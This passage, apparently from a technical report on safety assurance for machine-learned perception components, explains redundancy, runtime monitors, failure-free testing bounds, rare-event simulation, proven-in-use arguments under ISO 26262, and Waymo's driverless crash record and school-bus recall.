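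Developers would also have to show that the correlation is low enough. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, because the correlation depends on how often both subsystems fail together, which is the rare event that developers hoped to avoid counting. Butler and Finelli similarly conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability required of life-critical systems, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

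Separate channels can therefore save a lot of testing only if engineers have some other good argument that the channels fail independently. In the three-sensor car that Werling and colleagues use as an example, a small shared cause could easily escape notice. If the sensors fail independently, at least two miss a stopped vehicle in about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters. A shared cause, such as heavy spray, that blinds two sensors in 1 encounter in 10,000 would make the joint failure rate ten times higher, but there is about a 90% chance that it would never appear in 1,000 test encounters.

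The way a car combines its sensors also affects whether failures are independent. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) says that the usual method feeds camera, radar and lidar data into a single model of the surroundings. The sensors' overlapping fields of view provide redundancy, but the combined system may depend on all three. The paper recommends two channels that can each support safe driving on their own. Some causes of failure would still affect both channels. For example, a child behind a parked van is hidden from every sensor on the car.

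Acting on either channel also increases false alarms. If two detectors each give a false alarm in 1% of encounters and the alarms are independent, a car that brakes for either one brakes unnecessarily in about 2% of encounters. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms, but then a miss by either channel is enough to cause a failure.

### Monitors and diagnostic coverage

A runtime monitor checks a component while it operates and raises an alarm if something seems wrong. Hardware engineers measure its value by its diagnostic coverage, which is the share of dangerous failures that it catches:

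residual failure rate = original failure rate × (1 − diagnostic coverage)

If a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and a monitor catches 90% of those failures, the two together miss 1 in 10,000. This assumes that the car can react safely to every alarm in time. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that compared two programs and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. Stopping is usually safe for a train, but a car that brakes at every alarm on a motorway creates a new hazard.

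Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (2020), propose applying diagnostic coverage to neural networks. Their monitor uses the network's estimate of its uncertainty. They argue that engineers can choose a threshold, run the network on a test set, and count how many of its errors have an uncertainty above the threshold, without settling what an uncertainty of 0.3 means. Engineers should do this separately for each dangerous type of error, because a monitor that catches most cars mistaken for pedestrians may catch few overlooked pedestrians.

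Aravantinos and Schlicht justify borrowing this hardware method by arguing that networks show "a form of random failure", because slightly shifting a pedestrian in the image can change the network's output unpredictably. That argument is unnecessary because coverage is a share of the errors that occur in use. Engineers can measure it for a deterministic network as long as the test resembles real driving.

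Diagnostic coverage is the share of a detector's failures that a monitor catches, and it can be much lower than the share of unfamiliar images the monitor recognises. Suppose a detector misses 1,000 pedestrians during a test, 200 in unfamiliar scenes such as a snowstorm and 800 in ordinary scenes. A monitor that flags 95% of the unfamiliar scenes and none of the ordinary ones catches 190 of the 1,000 misses, so its diagnostic coverage is only 19%.

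Gottschalk and colleagues' measurements can be used to calculate the coverage of another kind of monitor, a second network that raises an alarm when it disagrees with the first. If both networks have error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the second network is right on a share (1 − ρ) × (1 − p) of the first network's errors.

| Second network used as a monitor | Error rate of each network | Correlation | Share of errors on which the second network is right |
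|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, separate training images | 10% | 0.58 | 38% |
| Photographs, separate training images | 34% | 0.65 | 23% |
| Digits seen from different angles | about 25% | 0.24 | 57% |

For two networks with few errors, a monitor that compares their outputs has a coverage of about 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. ISO 26262 describes a coverage of 60% as low, 90% as medium and 99% as high for hardware. A coverage of 90% would require a correlation of about 0.1, and 99% would require about 0.01. If the networks only decide whether a pedestrian is present, two wrong answers always match, but with more possible answers they may differ, so the monitor can catch some additional errors.

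The letter networks would also produce many false alarms. On about 7.6% of images, they disagree about whether the answer is right, and the first network was correct in half of those cases.

Monitors based on confidence have a different weakness. Sämann and colleagues note that modern networks tend to be overconfident and sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence. Engineers can rescale the confidence scores to better match measured error rates. But for a yes-or-no decision, the usual rescaling does not change which answers rank as least certain, so a monitor that flags the least certain 5% still catches the same errors.

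A second network may not help with confident errors either. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted images by the networks' combined uncertainty. The correlation between the networks' errors was close to 1 among the most confident answers and fell to between 0.23 and 0.45 in the most uncertain eighth of images. The correlations near 1 may be unreliable because the confident groups contain few errors, but they suggest that two networks share the errors that a confidence monitor misses.

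Missed pedestrians are particularly hard to catch with confidence scores, because a detector normally scores only the boxes it reports. The monitor would need to examine weaker detections that the threshold removed, or use other information, such as the sudden disappearance of a pedestrian who was visible a moment ago.

The most promising monitors therefore use different evidence from the network they check. A programmed lidar check that looks for any solid object in the car's path does not depend on what the network learned about pedestrians, so unusual clothing should rarely defeat it. Heavy rain could still affect both. To measure the check's coverage, developers need to collect the network's actual misses and count how many the check catches. A good network misses few objects, so the estimate will be imprecise. If the check catches 9 out of 10 misses, the 95% confidence interval for its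 coverage runs from about 55% to over 99%.

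## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

Once developers have a failure-rate limit for a learned component, such as one overlooked sign in 5,000, they have to show that the component meets it. The best possible test result is no failures, and developers can work out with a short calculation how long the test must be for that result to be convincing.

### Tests without failures

If a component fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance that it completes n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A component that is slightly too unreliable can therefore still pass by luck. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is almost exactly e^(−np), so to keep the chance of a lucky pass to α or less, the test needs

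n ≥ ln(1/α) / p trials.

Claiming a failure rate below p takes about 3/p failure-free trials at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%, because the natural logarithms of 20 and 100 are about 3 and 4.6. For the limit of one sign in 5,000, that means about 15,000 encounters at 95% confidence or 23,000 at 99%.

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires about 50% more trials, while making the failure-rate limit ten times lower requires ten times as many. A 95% confidence level means that at most 5% of components that violate the limit would pass the test. The probability that a particular component violates the limit despite passing also depends on what engineers had reason to believe about it before testing.

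The annex on probabilistic testing in IEC 61508 applies this formula to each Safety Integrity Level. IEC (2000) lists the following amounts of failure-free operation:

| SIL | Failures per demand | Demands, 95% | Demands, 99% | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours, 95% | Hours, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁹ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ |
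| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 4,600 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 460 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁶ |

Daniels and Tudor reproduce the table from the 2010 edition with 4.6 × 10⁵ hours in the last cell. That must be a mistake, because 99% confidence cannot require fewer hours than 95% confidence.

The table uses the strict end of each band. SIL 3 permits up to 10⁻³ failures per demand, which 3,000 failure-free demands would be enough to support at 95% confidence, but the table lists 30,000. One possible reason, given in Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, is that the software is only one part of a safety function and is allowed a tenth of the function's permitted failure probability. Ladkin and Littlewood's version of the table uses the lenient end, so its figures are ten times smaller.

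The numbers in the annex depend on conditions like those of Ladkin and Littlewood: representative inputs, independent runs and an adequate way to detect failures. In one of the annex's worked examples, a program has run at least 7.5 million times at several sites, but the engineers estimate that only one run in a hundred meets the conditions, so they count 75,000. If testers notice only half of a component's failures, a test with no observed failures has to be twice as long to support the same claim.

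### Tests with failures

Neural networks usually fail some of their tests, so developers need a version of the bound that allows for this. Let m = np, the average number of failures that a component exactly at its limit would produce in n trials. The chance that it produces f failures or fewer is

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + m^f/f!).

Testers find the value of m that makes this chance equal to α and then run m/p trials. At 95% confidence, m is 3 with no failures, as before, and 4.74 with one failure. Analog Devices explains an equivalent formula in ISO 26262, in which m is half the value in a chi-squared table for 2f + 2 degrees of freedom.

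| Failures permitted | m at 95% | m at 99% | Encounters needed to show 1 in 5,000 at 95% | Chance that a component with half the permitted rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 15,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 23,700 | 31% |
| 5 | 10.5 | 13.1 | 52,600 | 57% |
| 10 | 17.0 | 20.1 | 84,800 | 77% |

The last column matters to manufacturers. Butler and Finelli explain that a test can err by accepting a bad system or by rejecting a good one. The shortest test controls only the first error. A component with half the allowed failure rate will fail the 15,000-encounter test more often than not, so a developer may prefer a longer test that tolerates a few failures.

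The developer has to choose in advance how many failures to permit. Suppose the plan is 15,000 encounters without a failure, one failure occurs, and the developer then extends the test to 23,700. Under this policy, a component whose failure rate is exactly at the limit passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and each further extension raises that chance.

Daniels and Tudor write that the mathematical models require a test with no failures, and that testers who observe a failure must start again. This is right if the developers respond by changing the software. If they leave the network alone and count the failure in its measured failure rate, the test can continue as planned. Analog Devices reports that some engineers consider any systematic failure unacceptable and insist on fixing it and restarting the test. For a pedestrian detector, that rule would probably make testing endless,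 since no amount of retraining removes every error.

### One failure in 100 million hours

The ASIL D ceiling for random hardware failures is 10⁻⁸ per hour. To show with 95% confidence, by driving, that a network met the same ceiling, engineers would need 3 × 10⁸ hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day accumulates 36.5 million hours a year, so the test would take a little over eight years. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 340 years. If the test plan allowed for one dangerous failure and one occurred, the large fleet's test would take 13 years.

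Success would show that this version of the network, in this mix of traffic, causes a dangerous failure less than once in 100 million hours on average. It would provide little evidence about any rare condition within the mix. If 1 hour in 10,000 involves driving through smoke, the fleet would collect 30,000 hours of driving in smoke, enough to show only that dangerous failures in smoke occur less than about once in 10,000 hours.

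Most test driving provides no evidence about any particular hazard. In Werling and colleagues' example, a car meets a partly blocked lane once in 50 hours and is allowed one wrong response per two million encounters, which also comes to 10⁻⁸ wrong responses per hour. Showing that the car meets this limit takes six million encounters without a wrong response. That many would take 3 × 10⁸ hours to arise in traffic, but engineers could stage them instead. Twelve test tracks, each running one encounter a minute around the clock, would finish in about a year.

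Butler and Finelli calculate the same effect for computer systems in general. They take a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours and assume that each test input takes a tenth of a second. If the system receives ten inputs a second in use, the expected time until a test finds a failure is 1.14 million years. The expected time falls to 32 years at one input an hour and 16 days at one a month. They warn that slow systems usually need longer for each input, which offsets much of this reduction.

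Staging also requires assuming that the staged encounters resemble real ones in everything that affects the network. Six million repetitions with the same parked van would mostly repeat one trial. A test made up entirely of blocked lanes can't measure how often the car brakes needlessly on an open road.

### Three sample sizes for one braking system

The aircraft braking system has a looser target, so its developers could realistically test it in full. Pai requires the network to miss a sign in at most 10% of test images, and its true miss rate to be at most 12.4%. To relate measured rates to true ones, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent samples is likely to be from the true value:

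chance that the two rates differ by more than ε ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Pai sets ε at 0.012, half the gap between the two limits, and allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that the difference exceeds ε. Solving for n gives 26,393 images. Halving ε would quadruple that number.

Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true miss rate is, so the number of images it requires must be enough even for a network that misses half of them, the case in which results vary most. Pai mentions the normal approximation as a less pessimistic alternative. With the same ε and chance of error, and a miss rate of about 0.1, it requires 3.29² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.012², or about 6,800 images.

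Neither calculation tests the safety objective, which concerns overlooked signs. The failure-free bound does so directly.

| Test | Sample | Confidence | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | 26,393 independent images | 99.9% | The true miss rate per image is within 0.012 of the measured rate |
| Normal approximation | About 6,800 independent images | 99.9% | The same, as long as the approximation is good |
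| Failure-free encounters | About 15,000 encounters | 95% | The component overlooks fewer than 1 sign in 5,000 |

At 99.9% confidence, the last test would need about 35,000 encounters. Hoeffding's inequality would be a poor choice for such a rare failure because it doesn't account for how seldom the component fails. Using it to measure the share of overlooked signs to within 1 in 10,000 would take 380 million encounters.

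Each encounter yields many video frames, but the image tests require independent images, and successive frames are not independent. If developers cautiously use one image from each encounter, the Hoeffding test takes 26,393 encounters, more than the direct test needs at 95% confidence. The developers would still have to use the binomial formula to calculate the rate of overlooked signs from the rate of missed images.

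Using all 12 images helps if their misses are only weakly correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, the 12 images provide as much information as 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.1), or 5.7, independent ones, so about 1,200 encounters would be enough by the normal approximation. But a network with this correlation can overlook 0.8% of signs, in which case the 1,200 encounters would probably include about ten overlooked signs. The developers would notice this only if they counted signs as well as images.

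The direct test doesn't use the binomial formula but still needs independent encounters. Its 15,000 approaches to signs should cover the airports, seasons and lighting in which the aircraft will operate, in realistic proportions.

### The case that the strictest targets are out of reach

Civil aviation often requires much lower failure rates than the sign detector's. Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for a failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. They add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely use more than ten copies.

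Car makers have an advantage in gathering operating hours because they can put hundreds of thousands of identical copies on the road. However, most of those copies belong to customers, so the fleet that reaches 3 × 10⁸ hours in eight years produces nearly all of its evidence after the public has been exposed to the risk.

Butler and Finelli also examine whether developers could reach the target by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years, because by then the program would hardly ever fail.

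Real projects show a milder version of the same problem. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) analyses the debugging of a command and control system. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. A team that retrains a detector on the detector's mistakes should expect similar diminishing returns.

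Littlewood and Strigini express the limits of a clean record in another way. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of a program's failure rate, the chance that it survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. A 50% chance of running another 10⁹ hours would require 10⁹ failure-free hours first. A strong prior belief in the program's reliability would improve these odds, but that belief would need separate evidence to support it.

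Their argument also counts against relying on a disciplined process instead of measurement. If an organisation has applied its method to n products, all of which met their targets, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next product will also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product will miss its target. Littlewood similarly says of the aviation guidance for software that good practice is necessary for very reliable software, but that there is no evidence that it is sufficient. The difficulty of measuring a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ therefore does not by itself justify assuming that a carefully developed program has achieved it.

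Littlewood and Strigini argue that such targets are meaningful. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives a probability of about 0.1 that the failure ever happens, a reasonable requirement for one of many critical systems. They also accept that some complex products are very reliable. The Bell system's telephone switches, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. But engineers have no way to know that a product is this reliable before it has been in service for a long time.

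The best-known calculation for road vehicles is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND. It uses the death rate for whole cars instead of the error rate of one component. American traffic has about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. A real fleet would have some deaths, and estimating their rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

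Counting deaths avoids arguments about which missed pedestrians matter. Counting a component's misses gives results much sooner, because misses are far more common than deaths, but the safety claim then depends on the calculation that links misses to deaths.

Developers can fully test a learned component before release if its failure limit is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 demands. Littlewood reports that engineers ran a test of about 46,000 demands on the Sizewell B protection software. If the limit is one failure in a million demands or stricter, developers will usually need evidence besides a count of failure-free trials.

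### Rare-event simulation

Simulation makes trials quick to run, but a simple random simulation still uses nearly all of its runs on cases the network handles easily. If changes in light and dirt on the lens make a detector miss a particular pedestrian once in a million runs, it would take about 100 million random runs to see 100 failures. An estimate based on 100 failures has a typical error of 10%.

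Rare-event simulation, in a form called multilevel splitting, approaches the failures in stages:

1. Engineers run the simulation many times and score each run by how close the network came to losing the pedestrian, for example by the network's lowest confidence.
2. They keep the worst tenth of the runs and create slightly altered copies of them, discarding copies that score better than the cut-off.
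3. They find the worst tenth of the new set and repeat the procedure until the runs end in failure.

If failure is reached in six stages, each with a probability of 0.1 given the previous one, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Under ideal conditions, about 32,000 runs of this staged method give the same precision as 100 million random runs.

The method assumes that the score worsens gradually as inputs get closer to causing a failure. Littlewood and Strigini point out that ordinary software lacks this continuity because it fails on particular combinations of events, not from too much of some identifiable stress. A network's confidence often changes gradually as an image gets darker. But if the network also fails abruptly on some pattern of reflections, and no nearby image gives a poor score, the simulation can miss that part of the failure region and give an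 estimate that is too low.

A draft standard on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC (2025), outlines multilevel splitting and a related sampling method for estimating local robustness, meaning how a network responds to small changes around a given input. It requires developers to set the acceptable probability before the test. According to the draft, such methods can explore the input space widely and produce counterexamples, but they are not sound in the way formal proofs can be.

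Engineers who turn the result into a failure rate for the road also assume that the simulator produces dirt, darkness and pedestrians as often as they occur on the road, and that its images affect the network as camera images would. An error in these frequencies biases the estimated failure rate, and more runs do not correct it.

### Weighting by the operational profile

Developers can also test difficult conditions more often than they occur in operation. To correct for this, they estimate a failure rate for each condition and weight it by the operational profile, as in the calculation for Fleets A and B.

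Testing more often in the conditions where failures are concentrated can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose 1% of a detector's encounters with pedestrians happen in heavy rain at night, where it misses 10% of them, and it misses 0.001% in all other conditions. Its overall miss rate is then about 0.1%. Estimating that rate with a typical error of 10% of its value takes about 99,000 encounters drawn at random, but only about 3,700 if half of them are in heavy rain at night.

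That calculation sizes the test using the miss rate that the test is meant to measure. About 1,900 encounters in ordinary conditions would almost certainly produce no misses, and 1,900 trials without a miss show at 95% confidence only that the miss rate in those conditions is below 0.16%, which is higher than the overall estimated rate. The smaller test is enough if there is already good reason to think that the detector hardly ever fails in ordinary conditions. Otherwise, weighting doesn't improve on the 3/n bound when there are no failures.

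In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2023) estimate how likely a neural network is to misclassify a random input. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate how likely an input is to fall in each cell and how often the network errs there, and combine the two. The method uses many artificial variations around each real example, so one labelled image can provide more evidence than a single trial.

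In exchange, engineers have to assume that all the inputs in a cell share the same correct answer, and that their estimate of the profile is good even where they have few examples. Both assumptions are easier to defend for a handful of sensor readings than for camera images, because images have so many dimensions that nearly every cell contains no examples. *Quantifying Lower Reliability Bounds of Deep Neural Networks* (Scheerer, Take and Klamroth, 2024) instead uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates a model's uncertainty on examples kept out of training. Pai describes both papers as working upwards from data about a trained network, whereas Pai's own method works downwards from a safety objective.

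### Combining proofs with tests

A formal proof can remove part of the operational profile from the test altogether. Suppose a solver has proved that the network answers correctly on a set of inputs that makes up a share c of the profile. Failures can then occur only in the remaining share, 1 − c. If n trials drawn from the remainder produce no failures, the failure rate there is below 3/n at 95% confidence, so

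overall failure rate ≤ 3(1 − c)/n, approximately.

With c = 0.9, the limit of one failure in 5,000 takes 1,500 clean trials instead of 15,000.

This saves work if the testers can stage or simulate the unproven cases, or pick them out of a large store of recordings before paying people to label them. But if they wait for those cases to occur in ordinary operation, nine out of ten encounters will fall in the proven part, and they will need about 15,000 encounters to collect 1,500 from the remainder.

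The share c also needs evidence, because no solver can determine how often inputs occur. For a network like ACAS Xu, whose five inputs describe two aircraft, engineers could estimate c by comparing the proven ranges with records of real encounters. For an image network, c is close to zero, because a new image from the road will practically never be one of the slightly altered photographs that its proofs cover.

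In the verification competition, one network was provably robust on 66% of test images, but this doesn't mean that c is 0.66, because the figure counts images for which people had supplied the correct answer. On the road, a solver could show that small changes to the latest image would not alter the network's answer, but not that the answer was right, so a detector could be robust and still be wrong about a pedestrian.

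Proofs can contain mistakes too. Littlewood and Strigini note that when a proof is wrong, engineers know nothing about the true failure rate, which could be very high or very low. One simple way to account for this doubt is to add it to the test's chance of error. If there is a 1% chance that the proof or the estimate of c is wrong, and a 5% chance that the test result is misleading, confidence in the combined claim is at least 94%. With that 1% doubt, no number of trials could support a claim at 99% confidence.

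Littlewood describes an architecture that uses proof differently. Sizewell B has a complex software-based protection system, with about 100,000 lines of code, and a much simpler hard-wired system behind it. Nobody would believe that the complex system is perfect, but engineers can test it. The simple one might be open to proof. If it is imperfect, Littlewood pessimistically assumes that it fails whenever the complex system does. This gives

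P(both fail) = P(complex system fails) × P(simple system is imperfect).

Multiplying a tested failure probability of 10⁻⁴ by a 1% chance that the simple system is imperfect gives 10⁻⁶. At 99% confidence, testing for 10⁻⁴ takes 46,000 demands without a failure, whereas testing for 10⁻⁶ directly would take 4.6 million.

The multiplication requires only that the existence of a flaw in the simple system be independent of how often the complex one fails. This is more plausible than assuming that two programs fail on different inputs. A car could use a similar arrangement, with a neural network for detecting pedestrians and a short, provable program that brakes for any solid object in the lidar data. But a proof can show only that the program handles its data correctly. If heavy rain hides a child from the lidar, the backup fails even though its code has no flaw. Developers would therefore have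 to show that the whole channel, including the sensor, is very probably perfect, and they could do so for few perception systems.

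## Road data, prior evidence and software updates

When a failure-rate limit is too strict to verify by testing before release, developers can use the hours a component has already spent on the road as evidence. ISO 26262 permits this under the name "proven in use" (Part 8, clause 14).

### The proven-in-use argument

Schildbach describes "proven in use" as an exceptional way to bypass the standard's development process. It is meant for components that predate the standard, come from another safety-related industry, or are widely used off-the-shelf products. The SAFE Consortium's *Definition of COTS integration for SW and HW* (2014) goes through the clause point by point. The manufacturer must show that the field data are relevant and sufficient, and that no later change to the component undermines them. If the argument succeeds, it replaces the development steps it covers. The manufacturer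 must still integrate the component into the new car, test it there and validate the result.

The evidence is a count of incidents, meaning failures that the component caused and that could have violated a safety goal. Broken chips and software bugs are counted alike. Analog Devices notes that car makers use the calculation to show that the combined rate of random and systematic failures is low enough. So although ISO 26262 normally sets no failure rate for software, it accepts one here.

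The last column of the table assumes 100,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day.

| ASIL | Limit on incidents per hour | Hours needed without an incident | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 33 years |
| C and B | 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 3.3 years |
| A | 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 4 months |

These limits come from the first edition, but Analog Devices derives the same 12 million hours for a rate of 10⁻⁷ from the 2018 edition. The hours follow from the failure-free bound at only 70% confidence, since ln(1/0.3) is about 1.2. A component exactly at its limit therefore has a 30% chance of passing. At 95% confidence, ASIL D would take 3 × 10⁹ hours, or 82 years for the same fleet. However, the ASIL D limit is ten times stricter than the standard's limit for random hardware failures.

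A record with incidents can still qualify if it is longer. One incident roughly doubles the ASIL D requirement, to 2.4 × 10⁹ hours. A provisional status has a limit three times looser, which reduces the ASIL D requirement to 4 × 10⁸ hours. If an incident occurs during the provisional period, the manufacturer must either go back to the full limit or show that it has completely identified and eliminated the cause.

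*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) uses two historical cases to show what the conditions are for. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. The paper estimates that the machines had run for about 50,000 hours without a known failure by the day before the first incident. IEC 61508 requires 300,000 hours even at the lenient end of its lowest level, so a proven-in-use claim would have failed on hours alone. The Ariane 5 rocket reused a whole subsystem from Ariane 4, including its software, and its developers cut back on testing because the software had worked before. More hours on Ariane 4 would not have helped, because Ariane 5 accelerated differently. This difference made a number in the software overflow, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight.

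### Whether a retrained network can qualify

The clause covers changes to a component's design, implementation, environment, and configuration or calibration data. A network's weights closely resemble calibration data, since they are numbers that alter what fixed code does. Retraining is therefore a change even if the code stays the same, and the manufacturer has to show that the old record still applies.

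In ordinary software, an engineer can sometimes trace which functions a modified line affects. Morikawa and Matsubara argue that retraining a network makes such a detailed analysis impossible, so developers must revalidate the whole system. They conclude that a proven-in-use argument requires exactly the same software binary and the same chip. Proven in use is joint cheapest of their five concepts for making learned components fit the safety standards, but it is the only one that forbids retraining.

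The SAFE Consortium explains that a car's hours count only if its observation period exceeds the average yearly operating time of a vehicle. This rule makes frequent updates even harder to accommodate. Suppose that average is 365 hours and a manufacturer retrains its pedestrian detector every two months. A private car driven for an hour a day collects about 60 hours on each version. If every version counts as a new component, none of those hours would count, however many cars the manufacturer sells. A robotaxi that drives ten hours a day would pass 365 hours in about five weeks.

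A frozen network could in principle qualify as proven in use, provided that somebody notices its failures. If the lidar detects a pedestrian whom the camera network missed, the car brakes and nobody reports an incident. Analog Devices lists this masking by redundancy among the weaknesses of proven in use. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) requires that the record include such failures. Manufacturers could look for them by recording when sensors disagree, but those records would still leave out the pedestrians that every sensor missed.

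Ladkin also considers a client who wants to reuse an operating system that has run for 10⁸ hours without failure. A single trial of such a system is everything that happens between switching it on and off, and no such sequence is likely to occur twice. Ladkin concludes that the client could hardly show that future inputs will match the past ones, and calls the approach close to infeasible.

Taken literally, this is too strict, because it would also rule out field data for any camera, since no two drives produce the same images. A sample from an urn is informative even if every ball drawn has a different number, as long as later draws come from the same urn. A manufacturer therefore has to show that future images will come from the same kind of traffic, which is itself difficult.

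### What the driverless record shows

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, has the largest public record of driverless operation. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers, expected | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
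|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals use the exact Poisson method that Waymo applies to its crash rates. They treat the human figures as exact, although those figures are also uncertain, mainly because of how Waymo has to construct them.

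Waymo takes crashes from police reports and mileage from official estimates for the counties where it operates, leaving out motorways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The company counts every crash in which another road user or object touched one of its moving cars, regardless of who was at fault. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the comparison doesn't adjust for time of day because the official mileage is only a yearly average. The comparison also covers only cities that get little snow.

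People often don't report minor crashes to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are missing from police records and raises the human figure to compensate. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction falls from 82% to 74%. The airbag and serious-injury comparisons don't use the correction and show reductions at least as large, so the overall result doesn't depend on it.

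Earlier studies found similar reductions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a comparison at 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer injury crashes. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. The comparison with the latest cars is useful because some of the advantage over average drivers could have come from newer vehicles.

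Waymo staff took part in much of this research, including the insurance study, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Outsiders can check the crash counts against the reports that operators must file with NHTSA, and Waymo publishes its mileage for download. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids relying on an operator's mileage by comparing only the mix of crash types. If driverless cars are especially good at avoiding collisions at intersections, such collisions should make up a smaller share of their crashes. The paper finds that its results are consistent with those based on mileage. But the mix can't show whether the total number of crashes has fallen, because halving every type of crash would leave the mix unchanged.

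Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant one. At the average American rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The data are therefore strong evidence that the service injures fewer people than average human drivers would on the same city streets, but not that it would do so on a rural motorway in winter.

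### From a vehicle's record to a network's failure rate

At an average of 25 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles is about 11 million hours. That is slightly less than a proven-in-use argument requires at ASIL A and about 1% of what it requires at ASIL D. The record also covers whole cars rather than a single component. The cars use several kinds of sensor, many networks, conventional software and detailed maps, and staff can give a car extra information when it requests help.

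Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cars had to slow down for a pedestrian 10 million times. If the camera network missed 1 in 1,000 of these pedestrians and the other sensors, including lidar, caught all but 7 of the 10,000 misses, the fleet would have 7 collisions. It would also have 7 if the camera network missed 1 in 100,000 and the other sensors caught all but 7 of the 100 misses. The crash records would be identical, even though the first network misses pedestrians 100 times as often. A manufacturer that put the first network into a car without lidar would see far more collisions.

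Other drivers also affect the crash record. Waymo had 96% fewer injury-causing collisions between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones, which account for nearly half of its injury crashes. In some of those, another driver hit the back of a Waymo car, which better perception can't always prevent. To estimate a network's own failure rate, engineers need to count its errors in the logs, using the other sensors or human reviewers to find them.

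### The school-bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car stopping beside such a bus and then driving round its front while children were getting off. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA covering 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had already installed the remedy, a software update, by mid-November.

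Nobody was reported injured in these incidents, so they did not enter the injury statistics. A fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes can therefore still have a dangerous fault in every car. Such a fault appears in a crash record only after it has hurt somebody, and cars spend very little of their driving time passing school buses.

The recall supports the comparison with hardware only in part. The violations occurred unpredictably, and the school district could count them. Engineers could also have estimated a probability of failure on demand if they had known how many stopped buses the cars encountered. The bus cameras did not provide that number, but they recorded violations that the cars had not recognised as failures.

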